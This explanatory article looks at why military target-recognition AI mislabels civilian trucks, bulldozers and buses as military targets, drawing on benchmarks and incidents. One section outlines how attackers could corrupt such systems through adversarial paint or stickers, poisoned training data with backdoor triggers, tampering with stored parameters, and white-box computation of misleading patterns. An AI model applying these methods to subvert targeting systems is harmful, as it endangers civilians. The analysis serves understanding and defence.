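# Civilian vehicles mistaken for weapons by military AI, and attacks on the parameters of targeting systems

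## How a vision system labels a vehicle, and what its parameters are

Automatic target recognition software finds objects of military interest in images from cameras, satellites or radar, and labels each one, for example as a "tank" or "truck". The software is now usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions of stored numbers, called parameters. It can mislabel a civilian lorry as a military one because the two look alike from above, or because snow or smoke makes the picture unlike the images in the training set. Sabotage can cause the same error, since anyone who can read or change the parameters has a way to influence the result. This section uses the example of a drone a few hundred metres up, with its camera pointed at a truck on a road.

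### From pixels to a box on a screen

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. At a common working size of 640 by 640 pixels, that makes about 1.2 million numbers. A detector is a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and labels it, while a classifier only labels an image, or part of one, that it receives. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO and several European defence firms and institutes, ran eight families of detectors at this size on footage of tanks, armoured carriers, cars and vans. They followed the convention that an object is "small" if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, which is under 0.25% of the frame. On small objects seen from the air, no model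 scored above 10% on average precision, a measure that reaches 100% when a detector finds every object, raises no false alarms and places its boxes tightly. The models had no training on military images, and the team concluded that such training is still necessary.

The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image's pixels rather than comparing the image with a stored picture of a truck. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's numbers and adds up the results. A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives a large sum where dark pixels lie to the left of bright ones, as they may along the side of a cargo bed, and a sum near zero on plain tarmac. These sums form a new grid showing where the pattern occurs. Later layers run more filters over these grids and respond to combinations of edges, then to larger shapes.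 Engineers call all these responses features.

*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) divides a typical detector into a backbone that extracts features, a neck that merges fine and coarse feature maps, and a head that produces boxes and labels. The neck is important for aerial images because the same truck may span 200 pixels from a low-flying drone and 20 from a high one. Some systems also cut a large frame into overlapping tiles and process each separately, so that distant vehicles keep their detail. The review cites gains of up to 14.5% in average precision from tiling on aerial datasets.

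For each candidate object the head outputs four numbers that fix the box and one raw score for every entry on the class list, the fixed set of labels the model can give. Suppose the list has three entries and the truck scores 3 for "military truck", 2 for "civilian truck" and −1 for "bus". The softmax function turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. With K classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the share of class k is

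$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, so the shares are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The label is "military truck", and the largest share, 0.72, is the model's confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 7 from all three, which makes them −4, −5 and −8, leaves the shares unchanged. An object that resembles nothing on the list, such as a combine harvester, can therefore still be labelled a military truck at 0.72 because that was the least bad match. Designers can reduce this problem by adding a "background" class. Many detectors in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family instead apply a function called the sigmoid to each score separately, which turns 3 into 0.95 and −4 into 0.02. This helps with the harvester, but not with a civilian truck that looks like a military one.

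A confidence score of 0.72 means a 72% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. If it is, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The larger image classifiers they tested were overconfident. For a drone, the more pressing concern is domain shift, a difference between the training images and the images met in use. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors under domain shift, reports that calibration often deteriorates in these conditions and that calibration error can vary with the object's class and size. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that confidence scores on driving images became less reliable in poor visibility, though the effect varied by model. YOLO models kept a low calibration error,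 while DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest. RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, was the most accurate model overall on the military footage of Liezenga and colleagues. The most accurate detector may therefore not have the most reliable confidence scores, although none of these studies compared accuracy and calibration on the same military images.

The software then drops every detection that scores below a confidence threshold and reports the rest. A traffic system described in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) keeps only cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, and uses a threshold of 0.35, which its developers chose by inspecting detections by eye. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real vehicles. In *Connecting Vision and Emissions* (2025), a study of road traffic, the model found 93% of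 vehicles at the lowest threshold and fewer at each higher one.

A confidence threshold does not remove errors made with high confidence. In a street scene from *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the false detections included a nonexistent pedestrian, at 89% confidence, and a car labelled as a truck, at 76%. A threshold of 80% would have removed the mislabelled car but kept the false pedestrian.

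The operator sees a rectangle on the video labeled "military truck", perhaps with the score 0.72. The operator doesn't see the 0.27 score for "civilian truck" unless a designer chose to display it.

### What the parameters are and where they sit

The numbers in the filters are parameters, also called weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions of a colour image has 27 weights, plus a constant that the network adds to each sum. A whole detector has millions of parameters. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) gives preliminary figures for YOLO27, a recent generation of the family, of about 3.0 million parameters in the smallest version and 72.3 million in the largest.

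Nobody types these numbers in. Training starts from random values, or from the parameters of an earlier model, and works through a large set of images that people have labelled. Suppose the truck above is really civilian. The model gave the correct class a share of only 0.27, and a formula called the loss turns that into a penalty, the negative logarithm of 0.27, or about 1.3. A perfect answer would have cost 0. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Each parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

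new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

In this case the changes raise the score for "civilian truck" and lower the score for "military truck". After repeating this over many images, the engineers freeze the parameters. From then on, the parameters and the class list determine what the model outputs for any picture.

The choice of training images affects where a model draws the box around a vehicle. Most of the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested had learned from MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 everyday photographs. The team retrained them on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, which contains no tanks. In one example, the resulting box fitted the hull of an armoured vehicle but left out the gun barrel, because no vehicle in the civilian footage had one.

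On disk, a trained model is mostly a list of numbers. In training, these are usually stored as 32-bit floating point, in which one binary digit holds the sign, eight set the scale of the number and 23 hold its significant digits. To save memory and time, engineers often convert the trained model to 16 bits or to 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so a group of parameters shares a scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, for example, a stored 37 stands for 0.37. By simple arithmetic, the smallest YOLO27 model takes up about 12 megabytes at 32 bits and 3 at 8 bits, while the largest takes up about 289 megabytes at 32 bits and 72 at 8 bits. The format also determines how much damage one altered binary digit can do, which is the subject of research on bit flips.

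Converting a model to use fewer bits can make it less accurate. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) compared formats for a fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer made by Nvidia. With the same optimised software, going from 32 to 16 bits cut the time per image from about 12 to 6 milliseconds with little change in accuracy. Going on to 8 bits saved almost no further time and lowered average precision by 0.02 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best format also depends on the hardware. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that 8-bit models worked better on a Jetson Orin Nano, but 16-bit models worked better on the older Jetson Nano, which does not fully support 8-bit arithmetic. Knowing that a model runs on a small device is therefore not enough to tell which format it uses.

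The file may be stored in a data centre, where software searches satellite images or video that a drone sends back, or on the aircraft itself, where the detector works without a radio link. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) shows that a small computer can run a detector built for drone images. The detector processed 24.3 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory and drew 11.4 watts. To reach parameters in a data centre, an attacker has to get past its network defences and guards. A drone carries its parameters over enemy territory, and if it comes down intact, an attacker may be able to recover the storage chip, though encryption may still keep the file unreadable. Either way, a working copy is in the computer's memory whenever the detector runs.

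### Who acts on the label

A label has no effect until a person or a weapon acts on it, and military systems differ most in how that happens. In decision support, software proposes or ranks targets and a human approves or rejects each one. In target lock, a human picks the object, and the weapon's software keeps it in view and steers towards it, often after the radio link has failed. Because the human has already chosen the target, a wrong class label matters less than the software losing the chosen truck and switching to the car beside it. In autonomous target selection, the weapon itself chooses the object it strikes, and no human confirms the choice or reviews a label that has passed the threshold.

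These categories describe how people use a system at a given time, and one machine can move between them. The American Patriot air-defence missile, which Kelsey Atherton describes in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, is a well-documented example. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew followed the recommendation and fired, killing two airmen. In another incident of that war, the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the operator approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The US Army later restricted Patriot to manual engagement against aircraft, while its crews typically still engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. The shootdowns show that a human with the power to refuse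 may still approve a wrong label, but they reveal little about vision models because Patriot works from radar tracks.

How a model labels a vehicle is also a separate question from whether the vehicle is a military objective in law. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Every other object is a civilian object, and the laws of war add a rule for cases of doubt. A vision model judges a truck only by its appearance. If an army has requisitioned a bakery van to carry shells, the van may be a military objective even though "civilian van" is still the correct label for what the camera saw. An old army truck that a farmer bought at auction may likewise be a civilian object even though it looks military.

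### Counting the errors

A false positive here is a civilian object that the system labels as a military target. A false negative is a military target that it misses or labels as civilian. Recall is the share of real military vehicles that the system finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military. An operator looking at a flagged vehicle on a screen needs to know the precision most, and people misjudge it more easily than the other measures.

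Take a district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The system finds 90% of the military ones and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. A table of true classes against the labels a model gave, called a confusion matrix, sets out the results:

| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Civilian (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

The system flags 585 vehicles, and 90 of them are military. Precision is 90/585, or about 15%: of every 13 boxes on the screen, 11 surround civilian vehicles. Yet the system labels 95% of all vehicles correctly, a figure that would look respectable in a brochure. (A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99%.)

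If the false-positive rate falls to 1%, the number of wrongly flagged civilian vehicles falls to 99. Precision rises to 90/189, about 48%, so slightly more than half of the flagged vehicles are still civilian. For a precision of 90%, the system could wrongly flag only ten of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, a rate of about 0.1%. Raising the threshold alone is unlikely to achieve this, because the system would also miss some of the 90 military vehicles it had detected. Reducing false positives while keeping recall at 90% generally requires a better model or better images.

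Precision depends on the base rate, the proportion of military vehicles among all those in view. If the first system, with its 5% false-positive rate, were moved to a front line where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, it would flag 4,500 military and 250 civilian vehicles. Its precision would be about 95%, with no change to its parameters. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor predictor of precision in a city.

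This imbalance was severe in Iraq in 2003. Atherton cites a US Defense Science Board task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that caught every enemy missile and misread 1% of friendly aircraft (an illustrative figure, not Patriot's measured error rate) would produce 40 false alarms for every enemy missile it caught.

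With a longer class list, the confusion matrix gains a row and a column for each added class and shows which classes a model mixes up. An average over all classes combines errors that are harmless for targeting, such as confusing a bus with a lorry, with harmful ones, such as confusing a lorry with a missile launcher. It can therefore hide the false-positive rate for civilian vehicles, which is how often the model labels them as military. Some tests do not measure this rate. Liezenga and colleagues, for example, had to merge tanks, armoured carriers, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", to make models trained on civilian images comparable, so their results only measure how well a detector finds vehicles. They point out that a human would have to judge the threat from each one.

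### Three ways to corrupt the output

The errors described so far can all happen without an enemy. An attacker who wants the system to label the civilian truck as military, or to miss a tank, can alter the scene, the training data or the stored parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks in much the same way, by what the attacker controls.

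An attacker can change the scene without access to the computer, for instance by adding paint or stickers to an object so that the model mislabels the camera's picture of it. An object or image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. They also note that detectors are harder to defeat than classifiers, because the pattern has to work across many candidate boxes at different scales and under changes of distance, angle and light. The attacks they report from outside the laboratory tend to be crude, such as one man's use of wigs to defeat a face-recognition check.

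An attacker who changes the training data acts months or years earlier, slipping altered or mislabelled images into the collection. When the engineers train the system on those images, they unknowingly build the error into its parameters. Some such attacks leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw that causes a chosen error only when a chosen trigger appears in the image.

Finally, an attacker can change the stored parameters directly. The label can then be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the camera, the truck or the training images. Vassilev and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger during training or in the supply chain, where a supplier might add something to a model before delivering it. A deployed model's parameters can also change, either in its file or in the memory of the computer running it.

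An attacker who can read the parameters but not alter them can still use them to help work out how to change the scene. In training, engineers hold the image fixed and compute how to adjust each parameter to make the right answer more likely. An attacker with a copy of the parameters can hold them fixed and use the same calculus to compute how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. In the truck example, "military truck" leads "civilian truck" by one point of raw score, and the computation shows which patches of the bodywork would close that gap fastest if changed. Specialists call this knowledge of the parameters white-box access.

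Having the parameters makes an attack easier, but it isn't required. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that rely only on sending a model images and recording its outputs, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods. Other attackers design a pattern to fool a substitute model, and it sometimes fools the real one too. But an attacker normally can't query an enemy's drone, and can only guess how closely a substitute matches the model it carries. With a readable copy of the parameters and the software to run them, an attacker can test a paint scheme on a computer as often as necessary before anyone applies it to a truck.

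## Civilian trucks, bulldozers and fire engines in recognition tests

Public tests of military recognition models seldom give the share of civilian vehicles that a model labels as military. An Australian test from 2025 used both army and civilian trucks, and published pictures of the errors but not their number. A radar benchmark from the 1990s includes a bulldozer, so its error tables give this share for that one vehicle. A European comparison from 2026 put tanks and family cars in the same class. The US Air Force test behind the often-quoted figures of 90% and 25% was about missiles. None of these tests measures how often a fielded system would mislabel a bus or a lorry, but they help to explain why it might.

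### Trucks that share a chassis

Iveco, Tatra and Kamaz make army trucks that have the same chassis and much the same cab as their civilian models. In *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025), Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues trained two small neural networks to tell military vehicles from civilian trucks. They judged the existing public image sets too poor, so they tracked which vehicles were in use in current wars and collected 1,860 open-source pictures of military ones, including trucks, tanks, missile vehicles and armoured cars. They added these to the truck pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Some of the CIFAR-10 pictures show civilian models that also appear in those wars.

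A CIFAR picture measures 32 by 32 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues counted any object below that size as "small" in their comparison of detectors, and the truck in a CIFAR picture is usually smaller than the frame because the road and sky take up some of the space. Even if an eight-metre truck fills the width, each pixel covers 25 centimetres, so an antenna or a haulier's name on the door barely registers. Losing such details matters because army versions often differ from civilian ones only by added parts such as protective grids, antennas and missile mounts, as Maksymov (2026) points out in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation*, a follow-up to the 2025 test.

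One of the two networks was conventional. Each unit added up its inputs and passed on the sum if it was positive, or zero if it was negative. The other network replaced this cutoff at zero with a formula from quantum physics for the probability that an electron tunnels through a barrier. It also drew its parameters at random from learned distributions and averaged the output over several draws. Both networks ran as ordinary software. The team hoped that the tunnelling network would make mistakes more like a human observer's.

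The tunnelling network's training accuracy peaked at 99.06% and averaged about 92.13% after the 400th pass through the images. Training accuracy is measured on the pictures used to set the network's parameters, and a network can score well by memorising them. The paper doesn't report accuracy on new pictures or how many civilian trucks the network labelled as military, so its false-positive rate is unknown. The team acknowledges that its test set held relatively few military vehicles.

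In the paper's examples, the civilian trucks that the tunnelling network labelled as military had dark cabs, or pulled trailers with long green loads that could pass for missiles. The conventional network also mislabelled trucks with white cabs, which armies seldom use. Maksymov takes this as a sign that the tunnelling network's errors are more reasonable, but adds that the dataset is too small for a definitive conclusion. The evidence for a real difference between the networks is weak, because the paper gives only a handful of hand-picked examples and no totals. Even a real difference would not protect many people, since the driver of a dark truck hauling pipes is in much the same danger whether or not a human might have made the same mistake.

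Maksymov excluded civilian vehicles that fighters have taken over for combat, and he doubts that any near-term technology could classify them reliably. Excluding them was sensible, since appearance alone isn't enough to determine what a vehicle is being used for. However, such vehicles are common in the war that prompted his work, so the experiment doesn't cover them.

### A bulldozer among ten radar targets

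Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but the image has no colour, and a vehicle can look quite different from different angles. The standard benchmark for recognising vehicles in such images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. Its usual ten classes are two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The D7 is the closest of these to a civilian vehicle, although armies also own bulldozers.

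Researchers normally train a model on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) compares five older methods on this test. The weakest on bulldozers was a correlation filter called EMACH, which matches each image against a kind of averaged template for every class. These are its results for the tanks and the bulldozer:

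| True vehicle | Labelled T-72 | Labelled T-62 | Labelled D7 | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| T-62 tank | 1% | 86% | 0% | 13% |
| D7 bulldozer | 2% | 3% | 85% | 10% |

The filter labelled 5% of the bulldozer images as tanks and, to the nearest percent, 0% of the tank images as bulldozers. Most of the "other" labels for the bulldozer were also military. In total, the filter labelled 13% of the bulldozer images, or about 36 out of 274, as tanks, armoured carriers or anti-aircraft guns, and another 2% as the ZIL-131 truck. In a district where nearly every vehicle is civilian, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real targets.

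The other four methods labelled 98% or 99% of the bulldozer images correctly and none as a tank. Each first estimated which way the vehicle was pointing, which the EMACH filter does not do. Without that estimate, three of the four were much less accurate overall, and EMACH did better than those three.

Neural networks then came close to perfect scores on the benchmark. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, puts the average accuracy of published methods at 96.5% and 99.1% on the two most common ten-class versions of the test. The network in Furukawa's *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) labelled 2,409 of 2,420 test images correctly (99.55%). It recognised all 274 bulldozer images and labelled no tank as a bulldozer. Furukawa had removed five images of an armoured carrier because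 another object's radar shadow fell across them. Counting all five as errors would lower the score only to about 99.3%, but this kind of difficulty would arise constantly in use.

Later networks still sometimes confused bulldozers with military vehicles. A confusion matrix in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) shows 271 of 274 bulldozer images labelled correctly and three labelled as the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The network in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored 97.75% overall and labelled every bulldozer correctly, but it labelled some T-72 tanks as bulldozers. That error would spare a tank without putting a bulldozer driver at risk. The team suggests the confusion arises because both vehicles look rectangular from above, which is plausible but untested.

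The standard test that produces these near-perfect scores also uses the same individual vehicles, with the same serial numbers, in its training and test images. The D7 bulldozer, for example, is a single machine, number 92V13015. A network that labels it correctly in all 274 test images has recognised that machine from an angle two degrees lower than in training. This is weak evidence that the network would recognise a different bulldozer, or the same one with its blade raised beside a wall.

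MSTAR is still in use after thirty years, increasingly as a quick trial for new kinds of model. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), Ramirez, Overman and colleagues adapted a general-purpose model that takes in images and writes text. They trained only 4.2 million added parameters, about 0.06% of the total, on 3,112 radar images of the ten vehicles and a geometric test object. They then asked the model to name the object in 2,778 other images. The best of five snapshots from a single training run was 98.16% accurate. The lowest score was 92.6% and the average was 95.8%. The team warns that a snapshot chosen for its score on the test images may do worse on new ones.

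### Red paint, ground texture and file compression

A network's parameters can encode any regularity in the training pictures that helps the network reproduce the given labels. A regularity that has nothing to do with the vehicle is an accidental cue, and it fails as soon as the coincidence no longer holds.

The civilian trucks that Maksymov shows with a military label include a fire engine and a truck with a red cab. Their colour may explain the error. Maksimovic and colleagues had earlier noted that some of their training pictures show tanks or self-propelled guns firing with a bright red flame, and suggested that the network may have come to treat a patch of red as evidence of a weapon. They also mention that people associate red with danger, but a network trained only on labelled pictures cannot learn that association unless it is in the pictures.

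Nobody has tested the idea. An experimenter could recolour the fire engines and see whether the label changed, or remove the pictures with flames, retrain the network and see whether the error went away. The team did look through the misclassified pictures and found that each of the two networks had mislabelled a red vehicle. Both networks had learned from the same pictures, so a cue in the training data could explain the errors. Confusion over shape would explain them equally well, because at 32 by 32 pixels a fire engine is a large boxy truck with equipment on its roof.

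In the MSTAR dataset, the strength and texture of the radar echo from the ground vary with the class of vehicle, because the collectors did not randomise the recording conditions. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that networks given only patches of background from MSTAR images identify the class of vehicle in the original image more often than chance. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone recognise it significantly better than networks trained on the whole image.

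The 2020 survey, by contrast, inferred that background has little effect on performance, because the top-scoring methods included some that used small image patches and others that used large ones, with varying amounts of background. But a method can score well with a large patch because the background helps it. Tests on patches with no vehicle are more direct evidence, since the network can use only the ground to classify them. A network that relies on the ground could lose accuracy when a bulldozer stands on soil unlike that in its training images. The standard test would not reveal this, because its training and test images show the same ground.

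A recognition model can even use an image's file format as a cue. Ramirez and colleagues found that their model most often confused the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the BTR-70 personnel carrier with each other. The radar images of these two came from Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, while nearly all the others came from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They were also the only two classes whose images the team had converted to JPEG itself, using a separate program. The team suspects that the model had learned the traces of that program's compression, or something else peculiar to the site. If so, it could separate these two classes from the other nine without using any features of the vehicles, and would then have had less information for telling the two apart.

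### New angles and new sensors

Accidental cues are one reason accuracy falls when conditions change. Another is that a vehicle's real features can look different depending on the season, the sensor or the angle of view. The most quoted military example of such a domain shift comes from the US Air Force.

In 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Staff first gave an experimental recognition program data from a sensor used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from another sensor used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that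 it was right 90 percent of the time".

The 90% was therefore the program's own confidence score, not a measured accuracy, and Simpson did not say that anyone in the Air Force had believed it, although the headline's "success rate" could suggest otherwise. A 2026 Military Times article distinguished the two numbers but said the 25% occurred "in real conditions", whereas Simpson described only a test with a second sensor.

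The 25% figure is also uncertain. It is a general's spoken estimate, and he gave neither the number of images nor a definition of "accurate", which might mean the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. He did not name the program, and nothing in his account links it to Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program, which has its own accuracy figures. He discussed only missiles, so his account includes no false-positive rate for civilian vehicles.

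The test does illustrate that a program can remain confident when a change of angle makes it much less accurate. A confidence threshold of 80% would have stopped few of the errors if the program typically scored them near 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, calls such systems brittle because they learn from too many images of one kind, taken from one vantage point, and too few of any other. An air force can't easily fill that gap by photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, whereas the makers of driverless cars can go out and film more pedestrians.

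Training on simulated images is one way to get around the shortage, but it can reduce accuracy. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes networks trained only on radar images generated from computer models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, then tested on the real images. Accuracy was 80.58% with one simulator, 86.35% with another and 87.91% with both together, compared with about 99% for networks trained on real images.

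Accuracy on the bulldozer was unaffected, at 99%. The tanks were affected most, with only 76.1% of the T-72 images labelled correctly and 20.4% labelled as T-62s. Merging the two tanks into one class raised overall accuracy to 92.14%, so confusion between them, which would make no difference to civilians nearby, accounted for about a third of all errors.

For ordinary cameras, the comparison by Liezenga and colleagues is the most useful recent test. Its footage comes from the European project STORE and is not public, so none of the eight families of detectors tested can have been trained on it. The 3,316 frames come from 80 videos, which were filmed at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye in France and near Kongsberg in Norway, partly in snow. Annotators marked 5,269 vehicles and 5,414 people by hand. The vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, armoured carriers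 and self-propelled howitzers, as well as civilian cars and vans.

The largest version of RT-DETR that the team ran had the best average precision, 29.3%. Under the fairly lenient rule used, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The same model scored 29.7% on footage filmed from the ground and 18.7% on footage filmed from the air.

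For a smaller version of RT-DETR, retraining on civilian drone footage raised average precision on aerial footage from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered it on ground footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the camera angle, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. The team lists this as a limitation.

The best score, near 30%, does not show how often the detectors confused cars with tanks, because the test counted civilian and military vehicles as one class. Most of the detectors had learned a class list with no entry for a tank, so the team converted eight of its labels, including "bicycle", "boat" and "airplane", into "vehicle". A detector that drew a good box round a T-72 and labelled it "boat" therefore scored a correct detection. Some of the models were trained on a larger list with separate entries for "fire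 truck" and "ambulance", but the team converted these to "vehicle" too, so the test does not show whether the models could have told an ambulance from an armoured carrier.

### A bus that is not on the list

A recognition model can also go wrong because the right answer isn't available. Ordinary classifiers must put every object into one of the classes they learned, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains. The usual MSTAR list has no bus on it. Suppose a drone's model knows four labels, all military, and a country bus drives into view. With invented raw scores, and those of a real missile launcher for comparison, the softmax function gives these shares:

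| Label | Bus: raw score | Bus: share | Launcher: raw score | Launcher: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | −2 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.00 |
| Armoured carrier | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Missile launcher | 3 | 0.84 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Army truck | 1 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.02 |

The bus is long, rectangular and on wheels, so "missile launcher" fits it best of the four labels. Its raw score for that label is only 3, compared with 9 for the real launcher, but softmax depends only on the differences between an image's scores for the four labels. The classifier therefore labels the bus a missile launcher with a confidence of 0.84, which is above the threshold of 0.8.

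No list of labels can cover every kind of road vehicle. Adding "bus" to the list and retraining the model with pictures of buses can fix the error for buses. If the new label then scores 7, its share is 0.98 and the launcher's falls to 0.02. The model would still have no label for a milk tanker, a horsebox or a mobile crane.

A model that doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels can make up names. The one that Ramirez and colleagues adapted writes its answer letter by letter, or nearly so, and isn't restricted to the eleven names it learned. By the end of training it had begun to produce names of vehicles that don't exist, including "DMP-28" and "D-72", the latter apparently a cross between the D7 bulldozer and the T-72 tank. An operator could see that such an answer was nonsense, but couldn't tell from the label "missile launcher" that the vehicle was really a bus.

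### Rejecting unknown objects

A better solution would be a model that can label an object as unknown, which researchers call open-set recognition. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines the task using training images labelled from 1 to K, where K is the number of known classes. Images encountered in use may belong to any of those classes or to class K + 1, which covers everything else. The model should label the known objects correctly and put the rest into class K + 1, although the training images include no examples of that class.

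The simplest method rejects any object whose highest raw score is below a set minimum. In the invented example, a minimum of 6 would reject the bus, which scores 3, and keep the launcher, which scores 9. But a launcher half hidden by smoke might score only 5 and be rejected too, while a civilian crane on the same eight-wheeled chassis might score 8 and be kept.

Radar researchers tried this kind of rejection long before the current networks. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* describes an early experiment in which the EMACH filter had three target classes, a tank and two armoured vehicles. The D7 bulldozer and a howitzer served as "confusers", vehicles the filter should reject. The 2016 work applies a similar rule to its own method, which calculates how well an image fits each class and rejects the image if every result falls below a threshold set by experiment. In its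 plots of detections against false alarms, the method did better than the older ones.

OpenMax, an early open-set method, uses the pattern of activity in one of a neural network's last layers, not only the final scores. It measures how far the pattern for a new image lies from the typical pattern for the chosen class, and converts an unusually large distance into a probability of rejection. According to the 2025 survey, this approach rejected many unknown and deliberately misleading images. The underlying difficulty, according to the survey, is that the range of possible unknown objects is enormous, and a model has to generalise to all of it while staying accurate on the known classes.

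Later work extended the idea from classifiers to detectors. *MVT* (2025), a study of labelling land cover in aerial and satellite images, describes detectors that flag unknown objects and add them to the class list once someone has labelled them. According to the paper, open-set methods produce fewer overconfident false positives. But the study covers crops and buildings, and a new crop usually resembles a known one less closely than a civilian Kamaz truck resembles an army one.

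Rejection is weakest for objects that are missing from the class list but resemble something on it. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that methods based on a threshold for a single score, including recent ones, widely accept such objects with high confidence. A stronger encoder, the part of a network that extracts features, can make the problem worse, so a better model may still misidentify the eight-wheeled crane.

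Chen and colleagues' method checks whether there is enough evidence for the class the model has assigned, rather than relying on a high score alone, and combines this check with a second measure across all the known classes. It sets the balance between the two using only known objects, which matters because nobody can collect the unknown ones in advance. Chen and colleagues compared methods at settings where each rejected the same share of known objects, so that none could look good by rejecting more. On that basis, their method substantially reduced the number of unknown objects accepted with high confidence. The tests used birds, aircraft types and a difficult selection of everyday photographs. Telling similar aircraft types apart is a fair stand-in for telling trucks apart, but the pictures did not come from a drone's camera in smoke, where the reduction might be smaller.

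Rejection also doesn't help when a vehicle's correct class is already on the list. Both networks in the Australian test had a civilian label available and still labelled civilian trucks as military, and "unknown" would have been the wrong label for those trucks too. When rejection does work, somebody has to decide what the system should do with an "unknown" object. A decision-support system can send it to an analyst for a closer look. If a weapon selects its own targets, no analyst reviews the object, so a rejected bus is safe only if the designers have programmed the weapon not to fire at "unknown" objects.

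## Project Maven and the vehicle struck at Barisha in 2019

Project Maven is the US military's best-known program for finding objects in drone video and satellite images. It is a decision-support system, so people decide whether to attack. On 26 October 2019, an American helicopter fired on a van near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor says the three were farm workers on their way home, while the Pentagon calls them enemy combatants. According to a book published in 2026, Maven had detected the van after human observers missed it. The label the software gave the van is not public.

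### From drone video to a commander's map

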